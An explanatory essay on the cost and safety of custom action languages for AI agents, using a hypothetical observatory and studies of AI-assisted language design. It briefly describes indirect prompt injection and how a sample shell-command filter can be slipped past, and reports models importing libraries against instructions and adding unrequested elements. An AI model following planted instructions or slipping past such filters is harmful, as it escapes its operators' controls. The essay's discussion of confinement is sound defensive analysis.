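# The engineering cost of custom action languages for AI agents, and the risk in AI-written adapters

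## Action languages, interpreters and adapters

An action language is a small programming language for one domain, in which an AI agent writes the actions it will take. Its programs can express only that domain's actions and the permitted ways of combining them. The usual alternative is to give the agent general tools, such as a command shell or Python interpreter, with which it can do almost anything its user account permits. An agent can do far less damage with a small language, which matters most where it runs equipment or works on live business systems. But a small language takes more engineering work, because someone has to design it, connect it to real devices and services, and repair the connections when those change.

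Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a large language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model only produces text, so a program around it reads that text, carries out the action it names, and adds the result to the model's next input. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe the same loop formally. At each step the model receives an observation, updates its memory, produces reasoning, and then picks an action from a set T of actions and tools. An action language changes T itself, whereas a better model improves the choice from it.

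A domain-specific language (DSL) is a language made for one field, as SQL is for databases. An action language is a DSL whose programs act on the world. The term "action language" also has an older, formal meaning in AI planning, where it refers to a notation for describing how actions change the state of the world, so that a planner can reason about them.

### A language for an observatory

In a hypothetical observatory, an agent may only point the telescope, focus it and expose the camera, and it must never point the telescope within 30 degrees of the Sun. *Integrating AI with Robotics Systems to Impact the World*, a developer's account of an early experiment with a language model and an astrophotography rig, considers a language with almost exactly these operations. The Sun rule is needed because a telescope concentrates sunlight on whatever sits at its focus. Software Bisque, which sells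 telescope mounts and the software to control them, warns customers not to point a telescope near the Sun when observing by day.

A program in the language might read:

```
point 14.05h +54.35d
focus
expose 300s x50
```

The first line gives the position of the galaxy M101 in right ascension and declination, the sky's versions of longitude and latitude. The last line is a request for fifty exposures of 300 seconds each.

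Writing these lines does not move anything by itself. The model's text goes to the interpreter, the program that checks an action-language program and carries it out. Its first part, the parser, checks the text against the grammar and turns it into a list of three actions with their arguments. A line that began with `delete` would fail here because the grammar does not include that word.

Next comes the rule check. The interpreter works out the Sun's position from the clock and computes the angle θ between the Sun and the target:

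cos θ = sin δ₁ sin δ₂ + cos δ₁ cos δ₂ cos(α₁ − α₂)

Here α is right ascension, converted to degrees at 15 degrees per hour, and δ is declination. In early December the Sun is near 16.8 hours and −22.4 degrees, about 84.5 degrees from M101, so the program passes. Antares is only about 6 degrees from the Sun then, so a program that tried to point there would get an error message, and the motors would not move.

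The interpreter then takes the actions in order and hands each one to an adapter, the code that turns one action of the language into calls on a real device, service or library. For `point` the device is the mount, the motorised stand that carries the telescope. Many mounts accept commands through ASCOM, a family of standard interfaces for astronomical equipment. Simpson, Denny and Van Noord (2025), in *ASCOM ALPACA API Reference*, give its purpose as hiding each device's peculiarities behind "a standard facade", and they specify a version that works over a network. With it, the adapter for `point` can be a few lines of code that send this request:

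```
PUT /api/v1/telescope/0/slewtocoordinatesasync
RightAscension=14.05&Declination=54.35
```

The mount's driver receives the two numbers and turns them into motor movements.

Even a request this short leaves the adapter some work. According to ASCOM's *AlpacaTelescopeSlewToCoordinatesAsync Method*, the call returns as soon as the movement begins, so the adapter has to keep polling the mount until it arrives. Otherwise, the interpreter will start focusing while the telescope is still moving. The call takes right ascension in hours and declination in degrees, and an adapter that confused the units would send the telescope to a position that was never checked, even though the program had been. The call also lets the mount choose the route, so a move between two safe targets can still sweep the telescope across the Sun. A serious version of the rule has to cover the path as well, perhaps by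 splitting long moves into short legs.

People who write such adapters often start from an API specification, a machine-readable list of a web service's operations and their inputs, usually in the OpenAPI format. ASCOM publishes such specifications for its network interface, using the Swagger toolset.

### The same agent with a shell

A shell is the text interface through which an operating system accepts commands. Anthropic's *Bash tool* documents how an agent uses one: the model names a command, the developer's application runs it in a session that stays open, and the output goes back to the model. The loop is the same as at the observatory. What differs is how much the application will run. On the observatory's computer the agent could write:

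```
curl -X PUT "$MOUNT/api/v1/telescope/0/slewtocoordinatesasync" \
     -d "RightAscension=16.8&Declination=-22.4"
rm -r /data/images/tonight
```

In early December, the first command points the telescope at the Sun, using the same request that the adapter sends. The second deletes the night's images. An agent could issue either one by mistake, just by getting a coordinate or a folder name wrong. The shell would also let the agent do useful things that the three-action language can't express, such as installing a program to compute a comet's orbit.

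Filtering commands is an obvious but weak remedy. Anthropic's sample filter permits nine commands and rejects the symbols that chain commands together, but Anthropic calls it "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary". The filter lets through a pipe symbol written without spaces. It also lets through `find`, one of the nine commands, with the option that deletes every file it finds. For enforcement, Anthropic relies on running the whole session inside a container or a virtual machine, isolated from the rest of the computer.

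Isolating the agent in a container would protect the images if they were stored outside it, but would do little to enforce the Sun rule. The agent needs access to the mount to observe at all, and if it can send the mount one pair of coordinates, it can send any pair. Whether a pair is safe depends on the coordinates and the date, so some code between the agent and the motors has to check.

### Effects, authority and confinement

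An effect is a change or disclosure outside the agent, such as moving a motor, sending a message or deleting a record. The authority of a piece of code is the set of effects it can cause, intended or not. Confinement is the guarantee that no program the agent can write causes an effect outside a stated set. If L is the set of programs the language accepts, E(p) is the set of effects program p can cause, and S is the stated set, then confinement requires that E(p) ⊆ S for every p in L. For the observatory, S might contain movements that stay at least 30 degrees from the Sun, focuser positions within the focuser's travel, and new image files.

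This standard is demanding because it covers every program. Even if a thousand test programs behave correctly, the next one may not. If the grammar is small and the interpreter is short enough to read line by line, someone may be able to show that the standard holds.

An agent limited to a short list of actions can still have a lot of authority. *LLMs Need a Smaller Executable World*, a 2026 essay by the developer of the telescope experiment, uses the software-hosting service GitHub as an example. GitHub's web interface offers a fixed list of operations, but one of them starts an automated workflow, and a step in that workflow can run shell commands. An agent with access to a few operations may therefore have something close to shell access on another machine. The GitHub case supports the essay's advice to judge a boundary by the external effects that its actions can ultimately trigger.

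Trusted code is code whose failure can break the guarantee, and together it forms the trusted computing base. At the observatory, this includes the parser, the rule check, the routine for the Sun's position, the computer's clock, the adapters and the mount's driver, but not the model. Arunkumar and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows malicious instructions planted in a web page or document. Even if a confined agent followed such instructions, the telescope would still stay away from the Sun, though it might waste the night's observing time.

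The adapters are an awkward part of the trusted code. The language can express three actions, but each adapter is written in an ordinary programming language. Unless someone restricts it separately, the adapter for `point` can open files and network connections as freely as the shell could.

### The range from function calls to full Python

Several designs fall between a fixed list of actions and a general-purpose language, and most of today's agents use one of them.

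The simplest action language is a set of fixed function calls. A tool server is a program that offers callable actions to an agent, today usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts more than 700 million downloads of MCP's development kits in 30 days and describes a server that connects agents to robots, from robot dogs to industrial machines. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the server answers a `tools/list` request with each tool's name, description and input schema. The agent's software then sends a `tools/call` request with a tool's name and arguments, and the server must validate them.

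An observatory could offer `point`, `focus` and `expose` in this way. A schema can keep declination between −90 and 90 degrees. It cannot compute the distance to the Sun, but the server's code can, so the Sun rule does not strictly need a language. Rules about order are harder to enforce. Suppose the observatory forbids exposures until the telescope has refocused after its last move. Each call arrives separately, and the July 2026 version of the protocol dropped sessions, so the server's author has to write the code that tracks earlier calls. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that a server that needs to keep state between calls issue an explicit handle, which the model passes back each time.

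Adding rules for combining the calls gives an action language in the full sense. The 2026 essay gives a rough formula, "domain API + composition rules + storable program representation". The interpreter then has the whole plan before the first step takes effect, and a person can read it too. With separate calls, a failure at the fourth step leaves three steps already done. But separate calls suit interactive work better, because the agent can look at each result before choosing the next action. There is also no sharp boundary between the two, since a web service that accepts one long request listing steps, their dependencies and what to do on errors is already interpreting a small language, even if its makers call it something else.

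The next option is a restricted subset of Python, and the telescope experiment shows why developers choose it. One task was to take fifty exposures of the galaxy M101 only while it was more than 30 degrees above the horizon, shift the telescope slightly after every five, and reset if the galaxy sank too low. That takes loops, conditions and variables, and a designer who adds them all to a custom language is rebuilding a general-purpose one. The developer chose Python instead and put the telescope's operations into a single class. A check of each program's syntax tree, the structure a parser extracts from code, halted on any import of outside libraries. The developer also used lists of permitted functions, a container and human review. The model handled the task, except that its program didn't save the photographs, which the review caught. In other trials, the model sometimes tried to import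 libraries despite advice in the prompt against it.

Ready-made versions of this arrangement now exist, but their developers offer different assurances. Pydantic's *Monty* is an interpreter for a subset of Python with no files, environment or network of its own. Programs running in it can reach the outside only through functions that the developer supplies. If those functions are `point`, `focus` and `expose`, the result is an action language with Python's grammar. The package's page, Docs.rs' *monty*, still labels it experimental. The AI company Hugging Face also built its own interpreter, which walks the syntax tree one operation at a time, bars imports by default and caps the number of operations. The company warns that a harmless-looking package such as `random` can give access to the operating system through its submodules, and its reference page, Hugging Face's *Python code executors*,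 says the interpreter "is not a security sandbox".

Loops and conditions also make a program harder to check. If a target's coordinates depend on something the program measures while it runs, the interpreter can't check the whole plan in advance. It has to apply the Sun rule at each call to `point`, perhaps halfway through the night's work.

Full Python is at the far end of the range. Hugging Face's *smolagents* supports agents that write every action as Python code, and relies on an isolated environment for safety. Laboratories often add their own checks. Berkeley Lab has an assistant for a particle accelerator with more than 230,000 process variables. The assistant writes Python, and the system analyses the code before running it. An operator may also review it first. DESY's *AI for Control Systems* describes an agent for observatory control rooms that checks each action step against deterministic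 rules.

Custom languages seem rare in practice. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) sorts 31 agent systems in particle physics and related fields by the interface each gives its agent. Twelve let the agent write free-form code, and eight restrict it to callable tools. Only one is described as using a domain-specific language with a constrained grammar. Most of these systems analyse data or run simulations, where a bad program wastes computing time but doesn't break hardware, so the count may understate interest in custom languages elsewhere.

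The telescope developer said cost was the reason for giving up the custom language. The 2026 essay argues that AI help has since lowered that cost, but gives no figure. Even a language with only the observatory's three actions would need a budget, and it is unclear who would pay for it. If an AI lowered the cost by writing everything, including the adapters that connect the language to the outside world, it is also unclear whether the language would still limit what an agent can do.

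## Estimating what a custom action language costs

A three-line telescope program takes almost no effort to write. Most of the work is in building the language and adapters it needs to run. *When and How to Develop Domain-Specific Languages* (Mernik, Heering and Sloane, 2005) divides DSL development into decision, analysis, design, implementation and deployment. The survey covers languages for human programmers, but an action language for an agent goes through the same phases and also needs adapters.

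### The cost items

Domain analysis comes first. Someone has to learn how the observatory works from its manuals, its existing scripts and the people who observe there. Mernik and colleagues describe turning this knowledge into a language by separating what varies between jobs from what stays the same. The target and exposure time vary, so each program has to specify them, while waiting for the mount to stop belongs in the interpreter because it is part of every job.

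Choosing the actions is a separate job, because the same analysis can support many languages. With only `point`, `focus` and `expose`, an agent can't follow a comet as it moves. Each action added to fill such a gap needs its own adapter and probably its own safety rule.

The grammar takes little work for a language this small, especially if it borrows from an existing one. Mernik and colleagues say that inventing a language from scratch can be extremely difficult, and they pass on another designer's advice: "Design only what is necessary." The interpreter for a plain list of actions is little more than a loop. The checker takes more work. It has to account for the Sun's position, the mount's path and whether the telescope has refocused since it last moved, and a mistake in the checker can destroy a camera.

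Error messages are easy to leave out of an estimate. An agent that reads "target is 6 degrees from the Sun, minimum 30" can pick another target, whereas one that reads "invalid program" has to guess what went wrong. Joshi (2026), in *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs*, counts errors phrased in the domain's terms among the benefits of a small language for agents. The model also needs documentation and worked examples, since it has never seen the language before. Any of this material placed in the model's input adds to the bill for every task, because AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text.

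Each action also needs an adapter. Even the short adapter for `point` has to poll the mount and get the units right. The last item is migration, which means updating the stored programs, examples and documentation that use the old version when the language changes. Mernik and colleagues add that training material, support and upkeep can take a lot of time if the language has many users.

### When a language pays for itself

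Mernik and colleagues write in their survey that the investment in a DSL has to pay for itself through cheaper development or maintenance later. They call measuring this an open problem, so they mostly list situations in which DSLs have succeeded. The situation most relevant to an action language is the need to analyse or verify programs. This is usually not feasible in a general-purpose language, because the patterns in the code are too complex or too poorly defined. The Sun rule is an example, because it is easier to check on a `point` line than in a Python program.

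They also warn that a software library often does the same job and costs less. A library gives programmers the domain's vocabulary inside a language they already know, and the survey suggests that most DSLs never develop beyond a library. Libraries have less of an advantage when the aim is to confine what an agent can do, because the developer then also needs a restricted interpreter, which adds back some of the work of building an action language.

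Adopting an existing language costs much less than making one, though finding a suitable one can be hard. Voelter (2020), in *Should you develop a DSL?*, advises companies to develop custom languages only for the part of their software that sets them apart in the market, and to use off-the-shelf software for the rest. By that rule, an observatory shouldn't invent its own commands for moving a telescope mount, but it might want a language for an unusual way of scheduling observations. The rule is about competitive advantage, but an owner may also want a custom language because of a hazard that the standard tools ignore.

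The savings have also changed since 2005. Mernik and colleagues reproduce estimates that a programmer delivers 30 to 50 function points a month in a language at SQL's level and 10 to 20 in one at Java's. Function points measure how much a piece of software does. Most of that gain disappears when an AI writes the programs, because the gain was in programmers' time. But a person may still read each program before it runs, and a bad program can still break something. An action language therefore has to justify its cost mainly through faster review and fewer accidents.

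### Measured effort in industrial projects

Few companies publish how much work it took to build a language. Tolvanen and Kelly (2018) collected ten cases in *Effort Used to Create Domain-Specific Modeling Languages*, two that they studied in detail and eight from published industry reports. These were modelling languages, in which engineers describe a product and a generator turns the description into code. Each language took 3 to 15 person-days to build, with an average of 10, including the generators and tooling.

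All ten projects used MetaEdit+, a tool from MetaCase, the company where Tolvanen and Kelly work. Teams using other tools have reported much larger figures. Tolvanen and Kelly noted in *Model-Driven Development Challenges and Solutions* (2016) that one team reported 3.5 person-years for tooling to model insurance products, and another 25 person-years for a commercial tool for UML, a general-purpose modelling notation. Those projects were probably bigger, so the larger figures are only weak evidence that the other tools require more work.

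El Kouhen and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, cited by Tolvanen and Kelly, in which the same language for business processes was implemented in five tools. The work took half a day in MetaEdit+, 5 days in the next fastest tool and 25 days in the slowest, even though the participants knew the slower tools' platform best. Some of the gap may come from drawing the language's many graphical symbols, because only MetaEdit+ had a visual editor for them. An agent that writes text doesn't need these symbols.

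Ten days is an optimistic estimate for an action language because it assumes a good tool, and because none of these projects had to guarantee that an AI agent could not cause harm. Evidence on maintenance effort is even scarcer. Tolvanen and Kelly point out that research has concentrated on creating languages, although developers generally accept that maintaining software takes far more effort than producing its first release.

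### A break-even condition

A language is worth building if

B + nA + MT < (S + L)T

Here B is the number of person-days needed to build the language, n is the number of adapters, and A is the number of person-days each adapter takes. The language is in use for T years. Each year, maintenance takes M person-days, the language saves S person-days, and it prevents losses equal to L person-days.

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose a group of observatories needs 12 actions and expects to use the language for two years. Building it takes 30 days, each adapter takes 2 days, and maintenance takes 20 days a year. Agents carry out 5,000 tasks a year, and checking the program for each task takes a person 2 minutes less because the program is short and readable. That saves 167 hours a year, or about 21 eight-hour working days. In the second column, AI help cuts the time spent on building the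 language and writing adapters by three quarters and leaves maintenance unchanged.

| Person-days over two years | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Building the language | 30 | 7.5 |
| 12 adapters | 24 | 6 |
| Maintenance | 40 | 40 |
| Total cost | 94 | 53.5 |
| Review time saved | 42 | 42 |
| Losses it must prevent to break even | 52 | 12 |

To justify the work of building it without AI help, the language has to prevent losses worth 52 days of work in two years, or about 2.5 minutes per task. Preventing one accident that would ruin a camera and two months of observing might be enough. With AI help, the language has to prevent losses worth only 12 days, which makes it much easier to justify.

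Maintenance now makes up three quarters of the engineering time. It takes 20 days a year, nearly as much as the 21 days saved on review. If the language prevented no losses, it would save less than two days over two years, even if building it took no time. Using it for longer would hardly help, because recovering the original 54 days spent on building and adapters would take about 65 years. Cutting maintenance to 10 days a year would help far more. With AI help, the two-year total would then be 33.5 days, which the savings on review alone would exceed.

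The saving of 2 minutes is also a guess. Joshi gives an example from testing distributed systems, where a scenario takes about 22 lines in ordinary Java and about 14 in a small language. The shorter version also leaves out decisions about when to advance the simulated clock and how to encode text, so the reviewer doesn't have to check them. Joshi argues that a reviewer can read it as the description of an experiment, but doesn't report how long either version takes to check. If an observatory would have run the agent's programs without reviewing them, the language saves no review time.

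L is just as easy to overstate. It should include only the losses that cheaper safeguards would not prevent. For example, an observatory that already enforces the Sun rule in a tool server can't include Sun damage to its cameras. It could still include the night's work lost when a plan fails halfway, if checking the whole plan first would have caught the fault.

### What general tools cost at the start

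The alternative takes very little work to set up. PyPI's *Nano SWE Agent* describes mini-swe-agent, a coding agent from a team at Princeton and Stanford. Its main class is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is a shell. With Gemini 3 Pro, now an old model, it reached 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software issues. A developer can move the agent into a container by replacing one function call. If a user wants it to do something new, such as propose a change on GitHub, its developers advise telling the model to work it out. In the formula, n is zero and B is perhaps a day.

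Custom tools can make an agent worse. *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* (Qu, 2025) describes an agent that answers staff questions about company data at Vercel, a web-hosting company. The team replaced 17 specialised tools with two, one that runs shell commands and one that runs SQL. On five test questions, correct answers rose from four to five, the average time fell from 275 seconds to 77, and the agent used 37% fewer tokens. Five questions are too few to prove much about accuracy. The team had also spent more time maintaining the old tools than improving the agent, which is a more useful finding for a budget.

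Vercel's shell took little engineering work partly because the company had already done some of the groundwork. It had defined its business data in a well-organised set of files, and Qu warns that an agent with access to messy data would just produce wrong queries faster. The shell ran in a sandbox, and Vercel says the agent reads the data warehouse through a read-only schema, so a bad query could give someone a wrong number but could not delete the records. A telescope agent can't be protected this way, because it can't observe with read-only access.

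One of the two tools that Vercel kept also runs a domain-specific language, SQL. *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, a later comparison by Vercel and the evaluation company Braintrust, found that SQL was the most direct way to work with structured data and used fewer tokens than the shell, which was better for exploring files and checking results. So a narrow language can cost less to run than general tools. But Vercel didn't have to develop SQL, and models already knew it well.

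### Familiar languages and cheap code

A new language has neither advantage. In *Programming Language Design in the Era of LLMs*, Gopinathan (2025) argues that the opportunity cost of a DSL has doubled as a result. The designer still has to build the language and its tools, and now its users also give up a model that writes Python fluently. Gopinathan's evidence is a chart showing that StarCoderBase-15B, a small model from before 2025, did much worse in languages that made up little of its training data. Those languages had millions of users, so models should do even worse in a language with none.

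StarCoderBase is too old to show how well today's models would do, but even slight difficulty would add real work. Gopinathan had in mind people who ask a model for code. With an action language, the model writes every program, so any loss of fluency affects every task. If one program in ten goes wrong because the language is unfamiliar, and a person needs 10 minutes to fix it, the example above loses about 10 days a year, half of the time saved on review. To avoid this, Gopinathan suggests having the model write a restricted form of Python, which software then translates into the DSL.

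In *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher (2026) expects more new languages to appear, having first thought that the amount of existing code would keep people using the old ones. Ronacher agrees that agents do better in languages they learned in training, but thinks that good tools and a stable language also matter. In Ronacher's experience, agents manage passably in Zig, a less common language that changes quickly, if someone points them to the right documentation. They often struggle with Swift, even though they know it well, because the tools for building Apple applications are awkward.

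Ronacher's main argument is that a new language no longer needs a large stock of libraries before anyone will adopt it, because an agent can port the missing ones with little work. For instance, Ronacher needed an Ethernet driver in JavaScript and had an agent write one, although versions already existed in Rust, C and Go. The argument is about general programming languages, but agents would also reduce the work of writing an action language's adapters. That would lower A, whereas Gopinathan objects that S will be smaller than the designer expects. Both can be right, and Gopinathan's point matters more for a team with many tasks and few adapters.

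The telescope developer gave up a custom language because of its cost and chose Python. *Integrating AI with Robotics Systems to Impact the World* also gave two other reasons for the choice: models wrote Python well, and it already worked with many robotic systems. By July 2026 the developer had changed position. *LLMs Need a Smaller Executable World* argues that AI can now help write the parser, the checks and the examples, so a team no longer has to predict how long a language will last before building it. The team can try the language on a few tasks and then keep it, save the useful parts or archive it.

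This extends an argument from the developer's earlier essay *Disposable Software and the Compressed Reality*. An AI took two minutes to build a website for comparing two versions of a dataset, a job that would have taken an hour or two by hand. The developer used the site for ten minutes and never needed it again. The developer argues that when a tool takes so little time to build, it makes sense to build one for a single decision.

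A disposable action language is harder to justify. A team that used one for a month would avoid most of the maintenance, but at 5,000 tasks a year it would save only 1.7 days of review in that month. The whole language, with its adapters, would have to take less work than that, unless it prevented a serious accident. It would also need much more testing than a comparison site, because a fault could point a telescope at the Sun. The 2026 essay identifies the real costs as maintenance and "context pollution", the clutter of outdated interfaces in the model's input. Building the first version cheaply doesn't reduce either. The essay's case for trying a language before committing to it is stronger, since a team that learns early that nobody uses its language can stop paying for it.

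### Who bears the losses

Costs and benefits often fall on different people, but the break-even condition adds them up as if they fell on one. For example, the developer pays for the language, but the telescope's owner has to replace a ruined camera. *Integrating AI with Robotics Systems to Impact the World* observes that when an AI's code runs on OpenAI's servers, any damage falls on OpenAI rather than the developer. It also says that people who control their own equipment have a strong incentive to keep the code safe, which people who rent equipment may lack.

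Suppose, again for illustration, that the language in the example would prevent 30 days of losses a year. Its benefits over two years would then total 102 days against a cost of 94, so it would be worth building even without AI help. But if the developer's contract covers only a quarter of the damage, the developer counts 15 days of prevented losses instead of 60. That reduces the benefits to 57 days, and the developer will choose the shell. The owner could change that by paying for the language or by asking for a contract that covers more of the damage. Even under the original contract, the developer would come out about 3 days ahead by building the language at the AI-assisted cost of 53.5 days.

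## Having an AI help design and build the language

Designing an action language means deciding what the actions are and exactly what each one does. Implementing it means writing the grammar, parser, checker and documentation. Even the observatory's three words require many design decisions. `focus` might run an automatic routine or move the focuser to a fixed position. If clouds arrive after thirty of the fifty exposures, the interpreter could wait, stop with an error, or carry on and save spoiled images. Someone who knows the telescope has to make these decisions, because they determine what the agent can do.

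Joshi and Fowler (2025), in *Conversation*, apply to this kind of work the computer scientist Fred Brooks's distinction between essential difficulty in software, which lies in the problem itself, and accidental difficulty, which comes from the tools, such as awkward syntax and set-up code. Joshi thinks that language models are good at reducing the accidental part. If that is right, AI help should make implementation much less work and design only slightly less.

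### Cabot's funding language

*Exploring the use of large language models in domain-specific language development* describes Cabot's 2025 attempt to build a complete DSL by telling an AI what to build. The language specifies how an open-source project handles sponsorship money, including who receives it and through which platforms. Cabot used Claude Sonnet 4 inside Cursor, a code editor that lets a model change files and run programs. The prompt linked to GitHub's sponsorship documentation and asked for four things, one at a time: a data model written as Python classes, a text syntax with a parser, a graphical notation with an editor, and a converter to GitHub's own file format.

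The data model came out close to the one Cabot had in mind, which Cabot had expected because AI models see many such structures in training. Writing the text syntax also went quickly with ANTLR, a popular tool that generates a parser from a grammar. A second version in TextX, a less common tool, took several attempts. Claude's output stated that it was unfamiliar with TextX, so Cabot pointed it to the official documentation. Claude then revised the grammar until both parsers gave identical results on a couple of examples.

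The graphical editor worked, but Cabot didn't consider it good enough for users, and its icons had little to do with the concepts they represented. A second attempt, with published advice on visual notations in the prompt, was hardly better. These flaws matter little for an agent that writes text.

Claude also added extra attributes to the data model and parts of a programming pattern that the project did not need yet, none of which Cabot had requested. A spare attribute only clutters a language that describes sponsorship, but an extra action in an action language could be dangerous. For example, many telescope mounts accept a `sync` command, which tells the mount that it is pointing at given coordinates. A model trained on a lot of telescope software might well add `sync` to the observatory's language. An agent could then give the mount a wrong position, and every later Sun check would use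 coordinates that didn't match where the telescope was pointing.

Cabot recommends recording who proposed each element of a language and who approved it, whether a person or an AI. Such a record would at least show where `sync` came from. Cabot also advises people to do the conceptual work themselves and to give the model a written description of the language's purpose, concepts and users. For complex and critical domains, Cabot thinks a team might leave the model out.

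Cabot calls the evidence anecdotal. It comes from one small language, with no record of how many hours the work took or would have taken by hand. It also goes out of date quickly as models improve. Cabot had hesitated to use the previous version of Claude for some language work that Claude 4 made practical.

### Things are easier to define than actions

The funding language has no actions, which seem to be harder for models to design. Mosthaf and Wąsowski (2024), in *From a Natural to a Formal Language with DSL Assistant*, had GPT-4o write 216 grammars for 18 subjects, from supply chains to origami. About half were correct at the first attempt. When a grammar failed to build, their tool sent the error message back to the model for another try, which repaired 86% of the faulty grammars. But the rules for behaviour, such as folding paper or stacking bricks, were often too simple to be useful.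 Error messages don't help with that problem, because a grammar that is too simple can still build without errors.

A larger comparison found a similar gap. *From What to How* (He, Chen and Cao, 2026) had seven models design 30 small software systems from written requirements and compared the results with human designs. It scored classes (kinds of thing, such as a flight) separately from operations (what the software does with them). The scores are F1, which combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of expected items it found, and a perfect score is 1. The best model reached 0.85 on classes, but no model scored above 0.59 on operations.

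The newest of those models dates from January 2025, so current models would probably score higher on both. The measure may also underrate the models on operations, because it gives no credit for a sensible division of work that the reference lacks. Two designers can agree that an airline has flights and still divide the work of scheduling them differently.

Unwritten requirements are a more serious problem for safety. In *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (2026), the model o1-preview found 93.6% of the core classes in written requirements. But all the models tended to miss requirements that the text only implied, including access control, which human experts added from experience. An astronomer might never write down the Sun rule because everyone at the observatory knows it, so a model working from the observatory's documents could produce a well-organized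 language that lacks its most important check.

### The Hexagons experiment

Lisha and Tsarfaty (2026), in *From Abstraction to Action*, tested whether a good vocabulary helps a model act and whether a model can invent one. They used Hexagons, a collection of 620 drawing tasks on a board of hexagonal tiles, with instructions taken from a game in which one player describes a picture for another to reproduce. Players abbreviate heavily, so the model has to work out which tiles to paint. For example, "a blue flower" stands for seven tiles in a particular arrangement.

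Each model did the tasks in three ways: listing the tiles directly, writing plain Python that computed them, and writing Python with HexaGen, a library the researchers designed by studying the training examples. HexaGen has 41 methods for drawing shapes, rotating and copying them, and finding neighbouring tiles. The researchers scored the finished boards by F1.

HexaGen gave the best F1 for all six combinations of model and reasoning setting. GPT-5.1, at its high reasoning setting, scored 0.765 with direct answers, 0.757 with plain Python and 0.831 with HexaGen. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.745, 0.793 and 0.853. People had scored about 0.82 in an earlier study. HexaGen made no difference on the most literal instructions but led by as much as 0.21 on the more abstract ones.

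The advantage also held in computer-aided design, where Lisha and Tsarfaty wrote eight functions on top of an existing Python library for modelling solid objects. With the most detailed instructions, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs that failed to run fell from 21.7% to 13.4%.

HexaGen still lets the model write any Python, so the experiment is about design rather than confinement. It suggests that a well-chosen vocabulary helps even strong models, but also that a designer can include too much, since the strongest models used only 23 or 24 of the 41 methods. An unused method in a drawing library matters little, but every action at the observatory adds engineering work, even if it is never used.

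The researchers then asked four models to write their own libraries. Each model received a minimal library, which could do little more than paint single tiles, and the training instructions with their finished boards. The procedure had three stages:

1. The model looked for patterns that recurred in the instructions and proposed methods for them.
2. It wrote code for each method, along with a small example and its expected result. The researchers' software removed any method that did not compile or did not match its own example.
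3. It wrote the documentation, which was all that the model would see of the library when it later did the tasks.

The researchers ran the search for patterns on all the instructions at once, on arbitrary batches, and on batches of similar instructions. They ran each variant three times, so every figure for a model-written library in this table is an average over three libraries.

| Library (F1 score) | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 30B | Gemma 3 27B |
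|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal library | 0.740 | 0.839 | 0.542 | 0.371 |
| Model-written, all instructions at once | 0.757 | 0.776 | 0.565 | 0.416 |
| Model-written, arbitrary batches | 0.745 | 0.828 | 0.480 | 0.389 |
| Model-written, similar instructions together | 0.704 | 0.788 | 0.531 | 0.441 |
| Human-written (HexaGen) | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.663 | 0.512 |

The human-written library scored highest in every column. In half of the twelve combinations of model and variant, the model-written libraries scored worse on average than the minimal library they were meant to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the four models at the task itself, gained nothing from any variant.

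Scores also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Using the same procedure, GPT-5.1 wrote one library that scored 0.816, close to HexaGen, and another that scored 0.700, below the 0.757 it scored in plain Python with no library. The two libraries covered roughly the same shapes and movements, but the weaker one treated the board as a rectangular grid, and seven of its ten methods depended on that assumption. Those seven methods ran without errors but painted the wrong tiles.

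Those seven methods had passed the check in the second stage, presumably because the model had written the examples under the same mistaken assumption as the code. Similarly, an AI-written checker at the observatory might fail to convert the target's right ascension from hours to degrees. In early December it would then calculate that Antares is about 107 degrees from the Sun, when the true figure is about 6, and let the telescope move. If the same AI wrote the tests, it might well make the same mistake in the expected answers. A person could catch the error by checking a few separations against an independent source.

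The models had no chance to test their finished libraries on the tasks and revise them. Lisha and Tsarfaty point out that the grid error would have shown up the first time the library ran. Newer models with that kind of feedback might do much better, though the experiment can't show by how much. Finding such an error by running the library produces only a few wrong tiles on a drawing board, but an observatory would have to look for it in a simulator instead of on the real telescope.

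### Joshi's two phases

Joshi's method keeps a person in charge of the design. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* divides the work into two phases. While the person develops the language, the model helps brainstorm by sketching alternatives and criticising the design. Once the vocabulary is settled, the model translates English requests into programs.

*Building Custom Tooling with LLMs* (Joshi, 2025) describes the design phase of a small earlier project. Joshi wanted to show diagrams one step at a time in PlantUML, a tool that draws diagrams from text. Claude proposed five ways of marking the steps, and Joshi chose one that marks only where each step starts, because markers for both ends could leave part of a diagram outside every step. Claude then wrote a parser whose first version had several logic errors, such as carrying the wrong content from one step to the next, which Claude corrected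 after the tests failed. Joshi made the decision about markers in a couple of sentences, but it depended on knowing how people would misuse the syntax.

Tickloom, Joshi's framework for building and testing distributed systems, needed much more design. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data, and bugs can depend on the order in which messages arrive. Joshi decided that every simulated computer would run in a single thread and advance in numbered ticks, always handling the network first and storage last. A model that writes a program for Tickloom doesn't have to make those decisions.

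On top of this, Joshi built the test-scenario language compared earlier with ordinary Java. One prompt described a textbook failure in which a new value reaches only one of three servers, so one reader sees the new value but a later reader still gets the old one. The model turned this into a scenario that used only the language's own terms for clients, reads, writes and delays.

The scenario language is a set of Java methods, and Joshi arranged their types so that each call allows only the calls that may follow it. A program that names an action before choosing a client does not compile. An observatory could enforce its refocusing rule the same way, by making `expose` available only on the object that `focus` returns. The compiler would then reject a program that took a picture straight after moving the telescope. It couldn't check whether the focusing had succeeded, though, and the observatory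 would still need a restricted interpreter, as with any library.

According to *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs*, designing and maintaining the language and its underlying domain model has a "real upfront cost". The benefit depends on having a validator and on keeping the language small enough to explain with a few examples. Joshi also notes that the strongest models have seen plenty of Java and PlantUML, so these successes don't show how well a smaller model would handle a truly new language.

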